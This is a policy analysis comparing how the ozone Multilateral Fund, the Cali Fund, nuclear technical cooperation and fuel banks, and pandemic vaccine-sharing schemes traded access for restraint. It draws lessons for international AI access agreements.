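Providers had leverage as long as users needed something that only the providers could supply. Rooibos grows commercially only in one part of South Africa, so the industry cannot easily avoid South African rules by moving abroad. Most wild species are easier to get elsewhere. If Kenya refuses a permit, a company may find a similar microbe across the border, or in a botanical garden or laboratory that acquired its samples before the convention existed.

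Open databases removed most of the control that countries still had over their genetic resources. Once a sequence is online, laboratories anywhere can copy it without asking, and its country of origin cannot get it back, just as a developer cannot recall published model weights. The biggest database belongs to a government outside the convention. The 2024 decision says that members hosting or funding databases should make sure that operators follow the rules, which include telling users about the fund, but it only encourages non-members to do so.

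Governments could make users identify themselves and accept a contract before downloading genetic sequences. But the countries that host the databases control them, and few want a barrier that would slow down their own scientists. Researchers in developing countries also rely on free access. Copies of much of the existing data would remain available, so a contract would mainly affect sequences that nobody had uploaded yet.

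The order of events also favoured companies. They had the data before governments created the fund, so paying brings them only good publicity and a certificate of uncertain value. They are like a donor that already has a treaty signature and can break its promise with little consequence. Countries that hand over data or pass laws in return for promised access to AI would face the same difficulty if the access came later.

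Large markets could restore some leverage over companies, which still need customers even if they can get their data anywhere. Brazil's law already covers both samples of Brazilian genetic resources and information from them, and Brazil can enforce it against companies that sell there. The European Union or Japan could require companies to contribute to the Cali Fund before selling medicines or cosmetics, which would also address the complaint that competitors do not pay. Pakhi Das of the charity Plant-for-the-Planet told AFP in October 2026 that no country had, or was discussing, a law encouraging contributions to the fund.

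## Why the ozone fund was paid

By May 2025 the Multilateral Fund, which helps developing countries stop using chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, had received 5.06 billion dollars, nearly everything that rich countries had agreed to pay. A company loses almost nothing by ignoring the Cali Fund. But if rich countries hadn't paid into the ozone fund, poorer countries could have gone on making and using the chemicals, damaging the ozone layer that protects rich countries too.

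### The threat from China and India

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once cooled most of the world's refrigerators and expanded much of its foam. They drift into the upper atmosphere and break down the ozone that blocks ultraviolet light, a cause of skin cancer. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, rich countries agreed to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person could delay these cuts by ten years and increase their use up to that level in the meantime.

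China and India had about 2 billion people between them in 1990, so at 0.3 kilograms each they could have used 600,000 tonnes of CFCs a year. The whole world had used about 1.1 million tonnes in 1986. Halving the rich countries' use would have saved roughly 450,000 tonnes, less than China and India could have added. Both were using far less than 0.3 kilograms per person, but they expected millions of families to buy their first refrigerator, and neither had joined the treaty.

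Developing countries wanted someone else to pay for the switch to substitutes. The United States at first opposed a new fund, fearing that it would set a precedent for climate change, but dropped its opposition shortly before the London conference of June 1990. *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991), by Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator in 1987, describes the offer as 160 million dollars for the fund's first three years, plus up to 80 million more if large developing countries such as China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, and the first budget came to the full 240 million.

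### The parts of the bargain

Each rich country's share of contributions to the fund follows the United Nations scale of assessments, up to a maximum of 22 per cent, according to TEAP's *Assessment of the Funding Requirement for the Replenishment of the Multilateral Fund* (2026), a report by the treaty's expert panel on technology. The maximum used to be higher. GAO's *International Environment* (1997), testimony by the American government's auditors, put the United States' share at about 25 per cent.

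The duty to pay is less binding than the word "assessed" suggests. A government that pays late faces no fine, and the United States has paid its share from a budget account for voluntary contributions, which Congress has to approve every year. The trade publication Refindustry reported that some delegations questioned whether contributions were binding when governments negotiated the fund's budget in 2023. The scale does reliably give each payer a figure, which the 100 billion dollar climate pledge never did.

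The fund pays only incremental cost, the extra cost of complying with the treaty. Governments agreed on a list of covered costs, which includes new equipment, patents and royalties, training, and the early scrapping of machinery. A company that closes a chemical plant can also claim for lost profits and compensation to its workers. The rule protects payers from an open-ended bill. But a recipient roughly breaks even, so the money removes an objection to joining the treaty but adds little incentive to join.

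Trade limits gave countries that reason to join. Members had to stop buying CFCs from non-members in 1990 and selling to them in 1993, and they also banned imports of refrigerators and other goods containing CFCs from non-members. A country outside the treaty could escape these bans only by showing that it obeyed the treaty's limits on CFCs anyway, as Taiwan did. *International Trade and the Montreal Protocol* (Brack 1996) concluded that the trade limits helped persuade several countries to join, including South Korea, which had planned to expand its CFC industry. Staying outside meant losing trade, so under the joining condition set out earlier, a country could rationally join even if it doubted that all the money would come.

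An executive committee decides which projects to fund. It has seven members from paying countries and seven from recipient countries. A vote would require a majority of each group, but in practice the members negotiate until everyone agrees, which can take a long time. In 2016 governments added the Kigali Amendment, which limits hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), the coolants that replaced many ozone-destroying chemicals but strongly warm the climate. The governments asked the committee to draw up rules on HFC costs within two years. According to the Multilateral Fund (2025), the committee began discussing the rules in 2017 and agreed on most of them only in December 2024.

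Every three years, governments agree on a new budget for the fund. Before they do, the technology panel works out what the treaty requires of recipients in the coming period and multiplies the quantities of chemicals involved by typical costs. Payers often settle on less than the panel's estimate, but they start from a calculation, whereas politicians chose the 100 billion dollar climate goal as a round number.

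Developing countries also got a grace period because they needed time to find money and introduce alternatives, according to edie's *Developing countries begin freeze on CFCs*. Their CFC use did not have to stop growing until July 1999. It then had to fall by 50 per cent by 2005 and 85 per cent by 2007, and end in 2010. The fund opened in 1991, so recipients could watch the payers for eight years before their own first limit took effect. Later limits on other chemicals gave the payers reasons to keep paying after that.

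Article 5 of the treaty gives recipients recourse if the money stops. It states that their compliance "will depend upon the effective implementation" of financial help and technology transfer. The climate convention's wording is almost the same, but the ozone treaty adds a procedure. A developing country that has done what it can but still cannot comply because the help was inadequate may notify the treaty's secretariat. The other members must then decide what to do, and until they meet, nobody can start non-compliance proceedings against that country. No country appears to have used the procedure, but it would have been a serious threat from China, whose factories could have kept producing CFCs.

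### One refrigerator factory

Suppose a manufacturer wants to convert a factory that uses 40 tonnes of HFCs a year in household refrigerators to isobutane, a cheap coolant that hardly warms the climate but catches fire easily. This example uses the cost ceilings the committee agreed in 2024.

1. An agency that carries out projects for the fund, such as the UN Development Programme, helps the factory estimate its costs. The factory asks for 900,000 dollars: 600,000 for equipment and 300,000 for higher operating costs after the switch.
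2. The fund's staff remove 150,000 dollars for a faster assembly line, because the treaty does not require one. That leaves 450,000 for equipment such as leak detectors and ventilation.
3. Operating costs can count for at most 5.75 dollars per kilogram of HFCs, or 230,000 dollars. The total is now 680,000.
4. All support together may not exceed 13.76 dollars per kilogram, which reduces the total to 550,400 dollars.
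5. A company from a rich country owns a fifth of the factory. The fund does not pay for that share, so the grant is 440,320 dollars.
6. The committee approves the grant and adds a fee for the agency, typically a little under 10 per cent.
7. Engineers install and test the new equipment, and the factory destroys or disables the old machinery so that nobody can use it again.
8. The agency confirms that the factory has stopped using HFCs. The fund subtracts the 40 tonnes from the amount for which the country can still claim support.

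The factory pays for more than half of what it wanted. If the project is part of a national plan, the country receives the money in instalments, and the agreement usually ties later instalments to independent checks of how much of the chemical the country still uses. Import licences stop other companies from buying the chemical the factory gave up. A country with few or no such factories gets a fixed sum instead. One that uses less than 15 tonnes of HFCs a year to service equipment can get $135,000 towards cutting its use by 10 per cent, mainly by training technicians and customs officers.

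Projects sometimes go wrong. Petra Engineering, a Jordanian manufacturer, was going to switch its large rooftop air conditioners from HFCs to propane. In December 2024 the committee invited a proposal to use the project's equipment to make a different kind of cooling machine, but refused to add money. By May 2025 it had asked the UN's industrial development agency, which ran the project, to return the remaining money.

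### What the payers delivered

The fund had a weaker start than its reputation suggests. Governments had agreed to contribute roughly 1,006 million dollars for the years 1991 to 1998. By November 1998 the fund's income had reached 847 million, according to UNEP, so at most 84 per cent of the agreed money had arrived. Some of the missing money was late. Much of the rest was due from Russia and other former communist countries, whose contributions were set as if they were rich although their economies had collapsed.

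The fund's income reached 5,058 million dollars by May 2025, which is 104 per cent of the roughly 4,863 million in contributions due by the end of 2024. The income figure includes interest and some payments for 2025, so the actual payment rate was lower, though very probably above 90 per cent. The figure also includes promissory notes, which are governments' written promises to pay on demand.

By May 2025, the fund's projects had eliminated 498,605 tonnes of ozone-destroying chemicals, weighted by how much damage each chemical does, slightly more than the planned 488,766. This cost less than 9 dollars per kilogram. Worldwide, countries have phased out 99.5 per cent of these chemicals, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's administrative office. The campaign group EIA (2025) reports that developing countries are also ahead of schedule in phasing out HCFCs, the last major group of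 these chemicals that they may still use.

Asia and the Pacific received 61 per cent of the fund's approved money and accounted for 82 per cent of the chemicals eliminated. Africa received 10 per cent of the money. The fund pays for removing chemicals, so it has sent most of its money to countries with large industries, not to the poorest ones.

| Period | New contributions, in million dollars | Total budget, in million dollars |
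|---|---|---|
| 1991–93 | 240 | 240 |
| 1994–96 | 455 | 510 |
| 2003–05 | 474 | 573 |
| 2012–14 | 400 | 450 |
| 2018–20 | 500 | 540 |
| 2021–23 | 475 | 540 |
| 2024–26 | 526 | 965 |
| 2027–29 | 360 | 695 |

The difference between the columns is mostly money left over from the previous period. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 22–27 October 2023* (2023) called the 2024–26 budget the largest ever. New contributions were a record, but leftover money and interest made up 46 per cent of the total. The pandemic delayed talks on the 2021–23 budget, and governments settled it only in July 2022, halfway through the period, according to IISD's *Montreal Protocol Concludes Multilateral Fund Replenishment Talks*.

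In Kigali in November 2026, governments agreed on 695 million dollars for the ozone fund for 2027–29, made up of 335 million left over from earlier funding and 360 million in new contributions. The new contributions are the lowest since the fund's first three years and, after inflation, the lowest ever. Many delegates said the sum fell short of what countries would need, according to EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026).

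The payers could argue for giving less because the fund had 594 million dollars unassigned in May 2025. EIA, which wants more spending, criticises the committee for leaving money unused. The seven years of talks about HFC costs probably contributed to the surplus, since countries could not plan factory conversions without knowing what the fund would cover. Spending has since picked up, and in July 2026 the committee approved 111 million dollars for projects in 93 countries, according to the Multilateral Fund's *Landmark decisions define the 98th meeting of the Executive Committee* (2026).

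At the maximum share, the United States' contribution falls from about 39 million dollars a year in 2024–26 to 26 million in 2027–29. GAO had expected it to pay about 39 million a year in the late 1990s, so inflation had already reduced the real cost considerably. The United States still sat on the committee in 2025. It left the Green Climate Fund in January 2026, and its payments from 2027 will show whether it treats the ozone fund differently.

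### Substitutes that owners would not sell

The fund was much better at helping companies that used ozone-depleting chemicals than companies that wanted to make the substitutes. A refrigerator factory could buy new coolant and machines from several competing suppliers, but a chemical company that wanted to make the new coolant needed know-how from a few companies it might end up competing with.

According to Watal's account, a foreign patent holder asked Indian chemical companies for 25 million dollars for the technology to make HFC-134a, the main replacement for CFCs in refrigerators and car air conditioners. The companies considered 2 to 8 million fair. The fund's rules allowed it to pay for patents and royalties, but its committee would pay only what it considered reasonable, and no one could force the owner to sell. Under the treaty, members are to take "every practicable step" to transfer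 substitutes on fair terms, but this is about as hard to enforce as the similar clause in the climate convention.

South Korean officials made similar complaints in trade talks during the 1990s. South Korea counted as a developing country under the treaty but took no money from the fund, so it could not ask the fund to cover a licence. Its government financed research into Korean production methods instead. The Indian company SRF developed its own process and began making HFC-134a in the mid-2000s. Both countries met their obligations to phase out CFCs despite the refusals, but the refusals delayed competition and kept users in developing countries dependent on imports for longer.

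Many factories also received technology that soon became obsolete. Some switched from CFCs to HCFCs, which do less damage to ozone, then to HFCs, and now have to switch again because HFCs warm the climate. The fund will pay for second and third conversions under its 2024 rules. Better substitutes were not always available when factories first converted, but isobutane refrigerators were on sale in Germany by 1993.

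The fund's checks on factories missed at least one large violation. *Increase in CFC-11 Emissions from Eastern China Based on Atmospheric Observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) traced a rise of about 7,000 tonnes a year to eastern China between 2014 and 2017, years after the fund had paid China to stop making CFCs. Factories there had secretly gone back to using the chemical in foam, which scientists discovered from air samples taken in South Korea and Japan. Emissions fell after China cracked down. Atmospheric measurements also still show higher emissions than countries report for HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that some chemical plants release as waste, and in Kigali governments only encouraged each other to share data.

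### Competing explanations

Rich countries had an unusually large stake of their own in the treaty. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein 2007) reports a 1988 estimate by the US Environmental Protection Agency that cutting CFCs would cost the United States $21 billion. The benefits to Americans, mostly from skin-cancer deaths avoided over the following century and beyond, would be about $1.4 trillion if the country acted alone and $3.6 trillion if other countries also followed the treaty.

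Other countries' cooperation was therefore worth about 2.2 trillion dollars to the United States, which has paid the fund a little over 1 billion in more than thirty years. Even if that estimate was a hundred times too high, and developing countries accounted for only a quarter of the corrected figure, their cooperation would still have been worth 5.5 billion to the United States. No comparable calculation exists for the Digital Solidarity Fund, whose benefits would have gone almost entirely to people in other countries.

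Murdoch and Sandler (1997), in *The Voluntary Provision of a Pure Public Good*, tried to separate the treaty's effect from national self-interest by examining CFC emissions in 61 countries in the late 1980s. They found that a model in which each country acted in its own interest fitted the cuts well, and concluded that the early treaty may have been more symbolic than cooperative. Their data end before the fund existed, so their findings explain why rich countries cut their own use but not why they paid others to do so. Each rich country would have benefited just as much from China's restraint if other countries had paid the whole bill, so each had a reason to let the others pay. The agreed scale of shares probably helped with that problem.

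The ozone fund was easier to pay for because it needed little money. In 34 years, it received about as much as two weeks of the climate finance that the OECD counted for 2024. But a low cost is not enough by itself, because governments and companies have failed to pay much smaller sums. The Climate Technology Centre and Network needed only about 20 million dollars a year and received half of that.

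Some researchers give more credit to the chemical industry. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, endorsed international limits in 1986. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) argue in *There's Money in the Air* that DuPont expected to earn more from patented substitutes than from CFCs, a cheap commodity that many companies could by then make. On this view, grants to developing countries also created customers for DuPont and its few competitors. Parson (2003), in *Protecting the Ozone Layer*, disagrees. He finds that companies made rapid progress on substitutes after governments had agreed on limits, which suggests that regulation influenced industry more than the reverse. The fund also paid for many conversions to isobutane and similar coolants, which no large chemical company had patented. Still, donor governments would have found the fund harder to defend at home if their own companies had stood to lose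 from it.

Barrett (2003), in *Environment and Statecraft*, emphasises the treaty's design most, especially its combination of payments and trade limits. Once most of a country's trading partners had joined, staying out became costly, so each new member made others more likely to join. This explains the recipients' behaviour better than the payers', because the trade limits penalised countries outside the treaty but not members that failed to pay.

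The fund's move to HFCs is a partial test of why governments paid, because HFCs barely affect the ozone layer. The fund kept its rules, but its main benefit changed from less skin cancer to less global warming, a problem on which the same governments had often underpaid. Contributions still rose to a record in 2023, which suggests that the payers cared about more than ozone. Countries are also acting on HFCs. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that 91 countries have approved plans for HFCs and that world production and use peaked in 2023.

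That supports the view that the fund was paid because of its design, but the cost also stayed low, and American companies such as Honeywell and Chemours again had new substitutes to sell. They lobbied for the Kigali Amendment, which the Senate approved by 69 votes to 27 in 2022. We therefore can't tell whether contributions rose because of good rules, low cost or business support. The fall in 2026 is just as hard to interpret, because donors may have been losing interest or using up the surplus.

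The experience of the former communist countries is a reason not to give the assessed contributions too much credit. Russia and its neighbours could not draw on the Multilateral Fund because the treaty did not class them as developing countries. The Global Environment Facility, whose donors pledge voluntarily, spent roughly 200 million dollars helping them instead, and most gave up CFCs within about a decade. Rich governments therefore paid for the same kind of work without an assessed scale, though only for a small group of countries and a limited time. It is impossible to tell whether they would have kept paying China and India that way for more than thirty years.

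## Access traded for restraint or samples in nuclear and pandemic agreements

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, states give up nuclear weapons in return for a promise of peaceful nuclear technology. This is the closest precedent for offering access to AI in return for limits on dangerous AI, because the reward and the danger come from the same technology. The ozone fund, by contrast, helped countries replace chemicals with safer products. Under pandemic agreements, countries instead hand over virus samples and expect vaccines in return.

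### Article IV and technical cooperation

Article IV of the NPT recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. Members that can help must also do so, considering the needs of developing areas. Like the climate convention's technology article, Article IV sets no sum or deadline.

The main multilateral channel for this help is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which also inspects nuclear sites. Its technical cooperation programme supported 151 countries and territories in 2024, mainly in health and farming, according to the IAEA. It trains radiotherapy staff, for example, and helps farmers control pests by releasing sterile insects.

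Most of the money comes from a Technical Cooperation Fund. Contributions are voluntary, but members agree on a target every year, and a scale sets out each country's suggested share. The IAEA's *Technical Cooperation Report for 2024* (2025) shows that members paid 91.2 million euros of a 96-million target in 2024 and 828 million of 869 million over ten years, or 95 per cent in both cases. The G-77 and China (2026), speaking for developing countries, noted that the rate for 2025 was 99.6 per cent.

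A high payment rate is easier to reach when the target is low. The target rose by 14 per cent between 2016 and 2024, while prices in the euro area rose by about a quarter. With all other contributions included, the programme had 135 million euros in 2024. That is about 900,000 euros for each country it supported, less than a new radiotherapy machine usually costs.

The agency has had more trouble collecting the money its members owe. By June 2026 more than half of them had not paid their assessed contributions to its regular budget, and it had only enough cash to operate until mid-August, according to the European Union's *Financial situation of the IAEA* (2026). The United States and China, which together owe 45 per cent of that budget, have increasingly paid late. An opinion article, nuclear-news' *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources* (2026), points out that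 the only penalty for not paying is losing a vote after more than two years of arrears.

The comparison makes the voluntary fund look somewhat better than it should, because its 99.6 per cent is a year-end figure and the complaint about dues came in June. Still, it suggests that giving every country a published share can work about as well as a legal duty to pay. *International Atomic Energy Agency Technical Cooperation Fund 2026*, from Canada's foreign ministry, Global Affairs Canada, records the country's payment as a "voluntary assessed contribution", which blurs the distinction between a voluntary share and a legal duty.

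The IAEA's technical cooperation programme is a poor test of whether access leads states to show restraint, because any IAEA member can ask for help. Pakistan receives it even though it has nuclear weapons and never joined the NPT. Recipients also don't want help to depend on restraint. The G-77 and China reject "any form of conditionality" on technical cooperation, and India, another nuclear-armed state outside the NPT, delivered part of their statement.

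### Reactors in return for restraint

Reactors and their fuel are a much larger reward, and suppliers have set conditions on selling them. Since 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates exporters' rules, has asked its members to sell reactors and fuel only to countries that accept inspections of all their nuclear sites. In 2008 it exempted India at the United States' urging. India could then buy reactors and fuel without giving up its nuclear weapons, which made the reward less valuable to countries that had given them up.

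The United Arab Emirates made a more complete trade. In a 2009 agreement with the United States, it promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel, the two steps that can also produce material for a bomb. It then bought four reactors from South Korea, which now supply about a quarter of its electricity. But it had no known weapons programme to give up, and it could pay for the reactors itself.

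In 1994 North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in return for two reactors, with a target completion date of about 2003, and 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year until then. Inspectors confirmed the freeze, which lasted eight years. The oil often came late, and builders poured the first concrete for the reactors only in August 2002. Two months later the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, and the deal collapsed. South Korea and Japan had paid most of the more than one billion dollars spent on the reactors, which never ran.

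North Korea produced no new plutonium at the frozen site for several years, which shows that partial delivery can secure limited restraint. The case does not show that faster delivery would have saved the deal, because each side could point to the other's failure. The reactors were a weak guarantee for North Korea, because the suppliers could stop building at any time.

### Whether civilian help spread weapons

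*Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann 2009) found that civilian nuclear help increased the risk of nuclear proliferation, which it was meant to contain. In data on more than 2,000 bilateral agreements on peaceful nuclear cooperation signed between 1950 and 2000, countries that received more help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to acquire weapons. This was true even when the help consisted of training scientists or supplying research reactors. Fuhrmann concluded that "proliferation-proof" help does not exist.

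One explanation is that trained people and working reactors make a later weapons programme cheaper. For example, India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium made in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The United States had supplied the reactor's heavy water.

In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, Brown and Kaplow (2014) examined whether the IAEA's technical cooperation, which earlier studies had left out, was linked to the pursuit of nuclear weapons. They found that countries receiving help related to the nuclear fuel cycle, which covers making and processing reactor fuel, were more likely to pursue weapons. They found no such link for help with medicine or farming. This gives some support to the idea that providers can share narrow applications of a dangerous technology with little risk.

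Both studies have trouble separating cause from effect. A government that already wants a bomb has a good reason to sign civilian agreements first. In a separate study of the same agreements, Fuhrmann found that suppliers tend to help their allies and the enemies of their enemies, so countries with dangerous neighbours may both attract more help and want weapons more. Statistical controls for military threats can reduce this problem, but researchers cannot observe a leader's secret intentions.

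Others disagree about which kinds of help matter. Matthew Kroenig has linked the spread of weapons to sensitive help, such as help with enrichment or reprocessing plants. He joined the exchange with Fuhrmann in Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010), *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*. Hymans (2011) argues that civilian cooperation can even slow a weapons programme by giving a country's scientists more independence, including chances to leave for jobs abroad.

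Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, tested the related claim that nuclear power stations lead to bombs. Of the 17 countries that pursued nuclear weapons between 1954 and 2009, only five had begun a nuclear energy programme first, and only Argentina had a power reactor running. Another 28 countries had energy programmes and never pursued weapons. Miller accepts that reactors add technical ability, but finds that energy programmes also attract inspectors and spies, who may discover a weapons programme, and make a country more vulnerable to sanctions because it needs foreign fuel and parts.

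These results are compatible with Fuhrmann's because one study counts research reactors and training courses as help, while the other does not count them as an energy programme. India's test shows why that difference matters. With only 17 countries to explain, reclassifying a few cases can also alter the results. The evidence supports caution about enrichment, reprocessing and research reactors more than it supports refusing all civilian help. It also suggests that power reactors were fairly safe to sell partly because they left recipients dependent on suppliers, which recipients dislike.

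### A fuel reserve stocked in advance

A country that depends on imported nuclear fuel may want its own enrichment plant in case suppliers cut it off. *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel-Making* (Cleary, 2012) describes several proposals for dissuading countries from building such plants, including promises of fuel. The IAEA went further and bought the fuel in advance.

In 2006 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American charity, offered 50 million dollars, with backing from the investor Warren Buffett, on the condition that governments add 100 million. The United States gave nearly 50 million dollars, the European Union up to 25 million euros, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates 10 million dollars each, and Norway 5 million. The matching condition helped because if a government held back, the project could lose the charity's money as well as that government's contribution.

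Kazakhstan agreed to host the reserve, and the last fuel arrived in December 2019, thirteen years after the charity's offer. The reserve holds about 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, which can't be used in a bomb and is roughly enough for the first load of one large power reactor.

A country can buy from the bank if it meets these conditions:

1. It has lost its supply of fuel in exceptional circumstances and cannot replace it on the market or from another government.
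2. It has an agreement in force that puts all its peaceful nuclear activities under IAEA inspection.
3. The agency has found no diversion of nuclear material there, and its governing board is not considering any problem with the country's inspections.
4. It pays the market price in advance, and the agency uses the money to restock the bank.

The country does not have to give up its right to enrich uranium. Some developing countries had feared that a fuel bank would become an excuse to take away that right. The third condition still gives the board's members some influence, because a dispute over inspections can shut a country out just when it faces sanctions.

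No country appears to have used the bank. An emergency reserve would be expected to go unused while the commercial market works, so this is not a sign of failure. There is also no good evidence that the bank has persuaded any country to abandon enrichment. Iran continued enriching after the bank opened, and one reactor load would have been a small inducement for a country that saw enrichment as a matter of sovereignty and security.

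The bank also secures only one step in the fuel supply. A manufacturer still has to turn the uranium into fuel rods that fit the customer's reactor, and Miller counted only twelve countries that made them for the most common reactor type. Kazakhstan is landlocked, so the IAEA signed agreements with Russia and China to carry the uranium across their territory. The agency owns the uranium, but a customer in a dispute with Russia and its partners could still have trouble receiving it.

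### Flu samples in return for vaccines

Influenza changes constantly, so laboratories in more than a hundred countries send samples to a network coordinated by the World Health Organization (WHO). Companies use viruses from the network to make vaccines. In early 2007 Indonesia, which had more human deaths from bird flu than any other country, stopped sending samples. It had learned that an Australian company was developing a vaccine from an Indonesian virus, and it expected rich countries to buy up any supply in a pandemic.

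The 2009 swine flu pandemic supported Indonesia's fear. Rich countries had ordered most of the vaccine in advance, and Australia required its manufacturer to meet domestic needs before exporting to the United States. WHO eventually sent 78 million donated doses to 77 countries, but a review committee led by Harvey Fineberg found in 2011 that most arrived long after they would have been most useful.

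In May 2011, governments adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework. Countries agreed to keep sending samples of flu viruses that could cause a pandemic, and companies took on two obligations.

The first is an annual payment. Companies that use the network together owe 28 million dollars a year, half of what the network cost to run in 2010, and larger companies pay more. Normally 70 per cent goes on preparing for a pandemic, mostly by strengthening laboratories and disease surveillance, and WHO holds the other 30 per cent for responding to one. Companies paid well over 200 million dollars in the first decade, while the Cali Fund has received almost nothing.

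The companies' need for new samples probably explains much of this difference. Flu vaccine makers need samples from the network every year to make their ordinary products, so refusing to pay would risk a profitable relationship. There are also few of these companies, and the bill is well under 1 per cent of what the industry earns from flu products.

The second obligation is a contract for the next pandemic. A vaccine maker that receives viruses from the network must choose at least two commitments from a list. It can donate at least 10 per cent of its pandemic vaccine to WHO, reserve at least 10 per cent for WHO at an affordable price, provide antiviral medicines, or license its technology to manufacturers in developing countries. WHO has more than a dozen such contracts with makers of vaccines and antivirals, including GSK and the Serum Institute of India.

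The vaccine commitments apply to doses as the factory produces them. If a company that has promised to donate 10 per cent makes 20 million doses in its first month, it owes WHO 2 million that month and cannot wait until its home market has enough. This addresses the delays of 2009. But no flu pandemic has occurred since, so nobody knows whether governments would let the doses leave. The contracts bind the companies, but the governments of the countries where the factories are located have not signed them.

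### COVAX and the technology pool

The flu contracts did not cover COVID-19, so in 2020 Gavi, WHO and CEPI, which finances vaccine development, set up COVAX to buy vaccines for all countries, with donors paying for the poorer ones. COVAX aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021 but delivered a little over 900 million. It had delivered nearly 2 billion when it closed at the end of 2023.

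Donors had provided roughly 10 billion dollars by the end of 2021, so money was not the main obstacle that year. But much of it arrived after rich countries had signed their own contracts, which put COVAX further back in the queue. COVAX also relied heavily on the Serum Institute of India. India halted exports in March 2021 as infections rose at home, and the company did not resume deliveries to COVAX until November. By the end of June, COVAX was about 190 million doses behind schedule. Production problems at other companies and slow approval of new vaccines added to the delay.

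COVAX had contracts for these doses, but the contracts could not secure them once the Indian government intervened. Other governments also intervened. The European Union required permits for vaccine exports, and Italy refused one for 250,000 doses bound for Australia. The American government made manufacturers fill its own orders first.

Donated doses replaced some of the missing supply, but donors decided when to send them. According to UNICEF, poorer countries turned down more than 100 million donated doses in December 2021 alone, mostly because the doses were close to expiring.

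Sharing the technology could have reduced dependence on a few exporting countries. Costa Rica and WHO launched the COVID-19 Technology Access Pool in May 2020 so that companies could voluntarily share patents, data and know-how. Pfizer's chief executive, Albert Bourla, called the idea "nonsense" and "dangerous". The pool's first licence, for a Spanish public laboratory's antibody test, came in November 2021. The US National Institutes of Health later offered eleven technologies, and a Taiwanese company licensed its vaccine to the pool, but none of the makers of the most widely used vaccines joined.

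Drug companies were more willing to share pills than vaccines because they gave up less by doing so. Merck and Pfizer licensed their COVID-19 antivirals through the older Medicines Patent Pool in late 2021, letting other manufacturers supply about a hundred poorer countries. Manufacturers can copy a pill largely from its patent and published data, but to copy a vaccine they need its maker to teach them a complicated process. The licences also left the rich markets to Merck and Pfizer, whereas the worldwide licences sought by the newer pool would have put those markets at risk.

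### What could stop delivery

| Arrangement | Did anyone hold the good in advance? | Did a contract bind the supplier? | Could a government block delivery? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium bank | Yes, enough for one reactor | Not needed, because the IAEA owns the fuel | Yes, mainly the countries it has to cross |
| Influenza framework | Only some of the money | Yes | Yes, but no pandemic has tested it |
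| COVAX | No | Yes for purchases, usually not for donations | Yes, and India did |
| Technology pool | No | Only after a company chose to join | Rarely mattered, because so few companies joined |

Stockpiling the good removes the most risks, because the supplier has already handed it over. However, this works only for goods that can be stored, such as uranium, which lasts for decades. Nobody can store a vaccine against a virus that has not yet appeared, so for a new disease a fund can prepare only money, factories and contracts. Prepaid computing power has a similar weakness, because nobody can store computing time.

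A contract protects the buyer if the supplier finds a better-paying customer, but does little if the supplier's government wants the goods. Governments want vaccines most when everyone else does too. Factories in several countries would reduce that risk, unless they all depended on ingredients from the same place. COVAX might have come closer to its 2021 target if it had ordered earlier and from more countries, although few places could then make vaccines on a large scale.

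### The unfinished annex to the Pandemic Agreement

Governments tried to settle these matters in the Pandemic Agreement, a treaty adopted on 20 May 2025, according to WHO. Under it, participating companies would aim to give WHO access to 20 per cent of the vaccines, medicines and tests they make during a pandemic emergency, with at least 10 per cent as a donation. The details depend on an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing, which countries must adopt before they can sign the agreement.

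Negotiators missed the original May 2026 deadline for the WHO Pandemic Agreement's annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS) and gave themselves another year. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) describes two competing designs, one from African countries and one from the European Union. Both include a network of laboratories, recognised databases of genetic sequences and binding contracts. They differ on where samples and data should be held, how to treat sequences that are already public, and when a company's obligations begin.

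Governments also disagree about how much of the contracts to write now. More than 80 states, many of them African, proposed complete standard contracts in December 2025. Under the alternative, the annex would set only minimum terms and WHO would negotiate the rest with each manufacturer. Standard contracts would stop individual companies from bargaining for weaker terms, but companies might refuse to sign terms that do not suit their products. WHO's flu contracts fall between the two approaches, since companies choose terms from a fixed list.

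Talks in September 2026 again produced no consensus, even on which pathogens the annex should cover (Ramakrishnan 2026, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*). One open question is whether to exclude influenza, which already has its own framework. In November, Anne-Claire Amprou, a French ambassador who had helped lead the earlier negotiations, joined the leadership of the annex talks (Cullinan 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). That month's round ended on 13 November with member states again committing to finish by May 2027 (WHO 2026, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*).

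Love (2026), in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, doubts that access to samples gives countries reliable leverage, because companies can often get the same pathogen elsewhere. COVID-19 supports this doubt. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and Moderna designed its vaccine from it within days, without needing a sample. Love would attach the duty to share to the approval and sale of pandemic products, because a company cannot avoid regulators as easily as it can avoid a particular laboratory.

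This is a stronger point of control, like requiring companies to pay the Cali Fund before they can sell medicines. But it works only if countries with large markets adopt the rule before a pandemic. Once people are dying, a government is unlikely to keep an effective vaccine from its own population just because the manufacturer has not promised doses to others.

Neither approach would stop export bans. Under the agreement, emergency trade measures should be targeted, proportionate and temporary, but a government facing a deadly outbreak could argue that its ban was all three. The agreement also needs 60 ratifications to take effect. The United States, where Pfizer and Moderna are based, left WHO in January 2026. Those companies could still sign contracts with WHO, but the American government would have no obligation to allow the doses to be exported.

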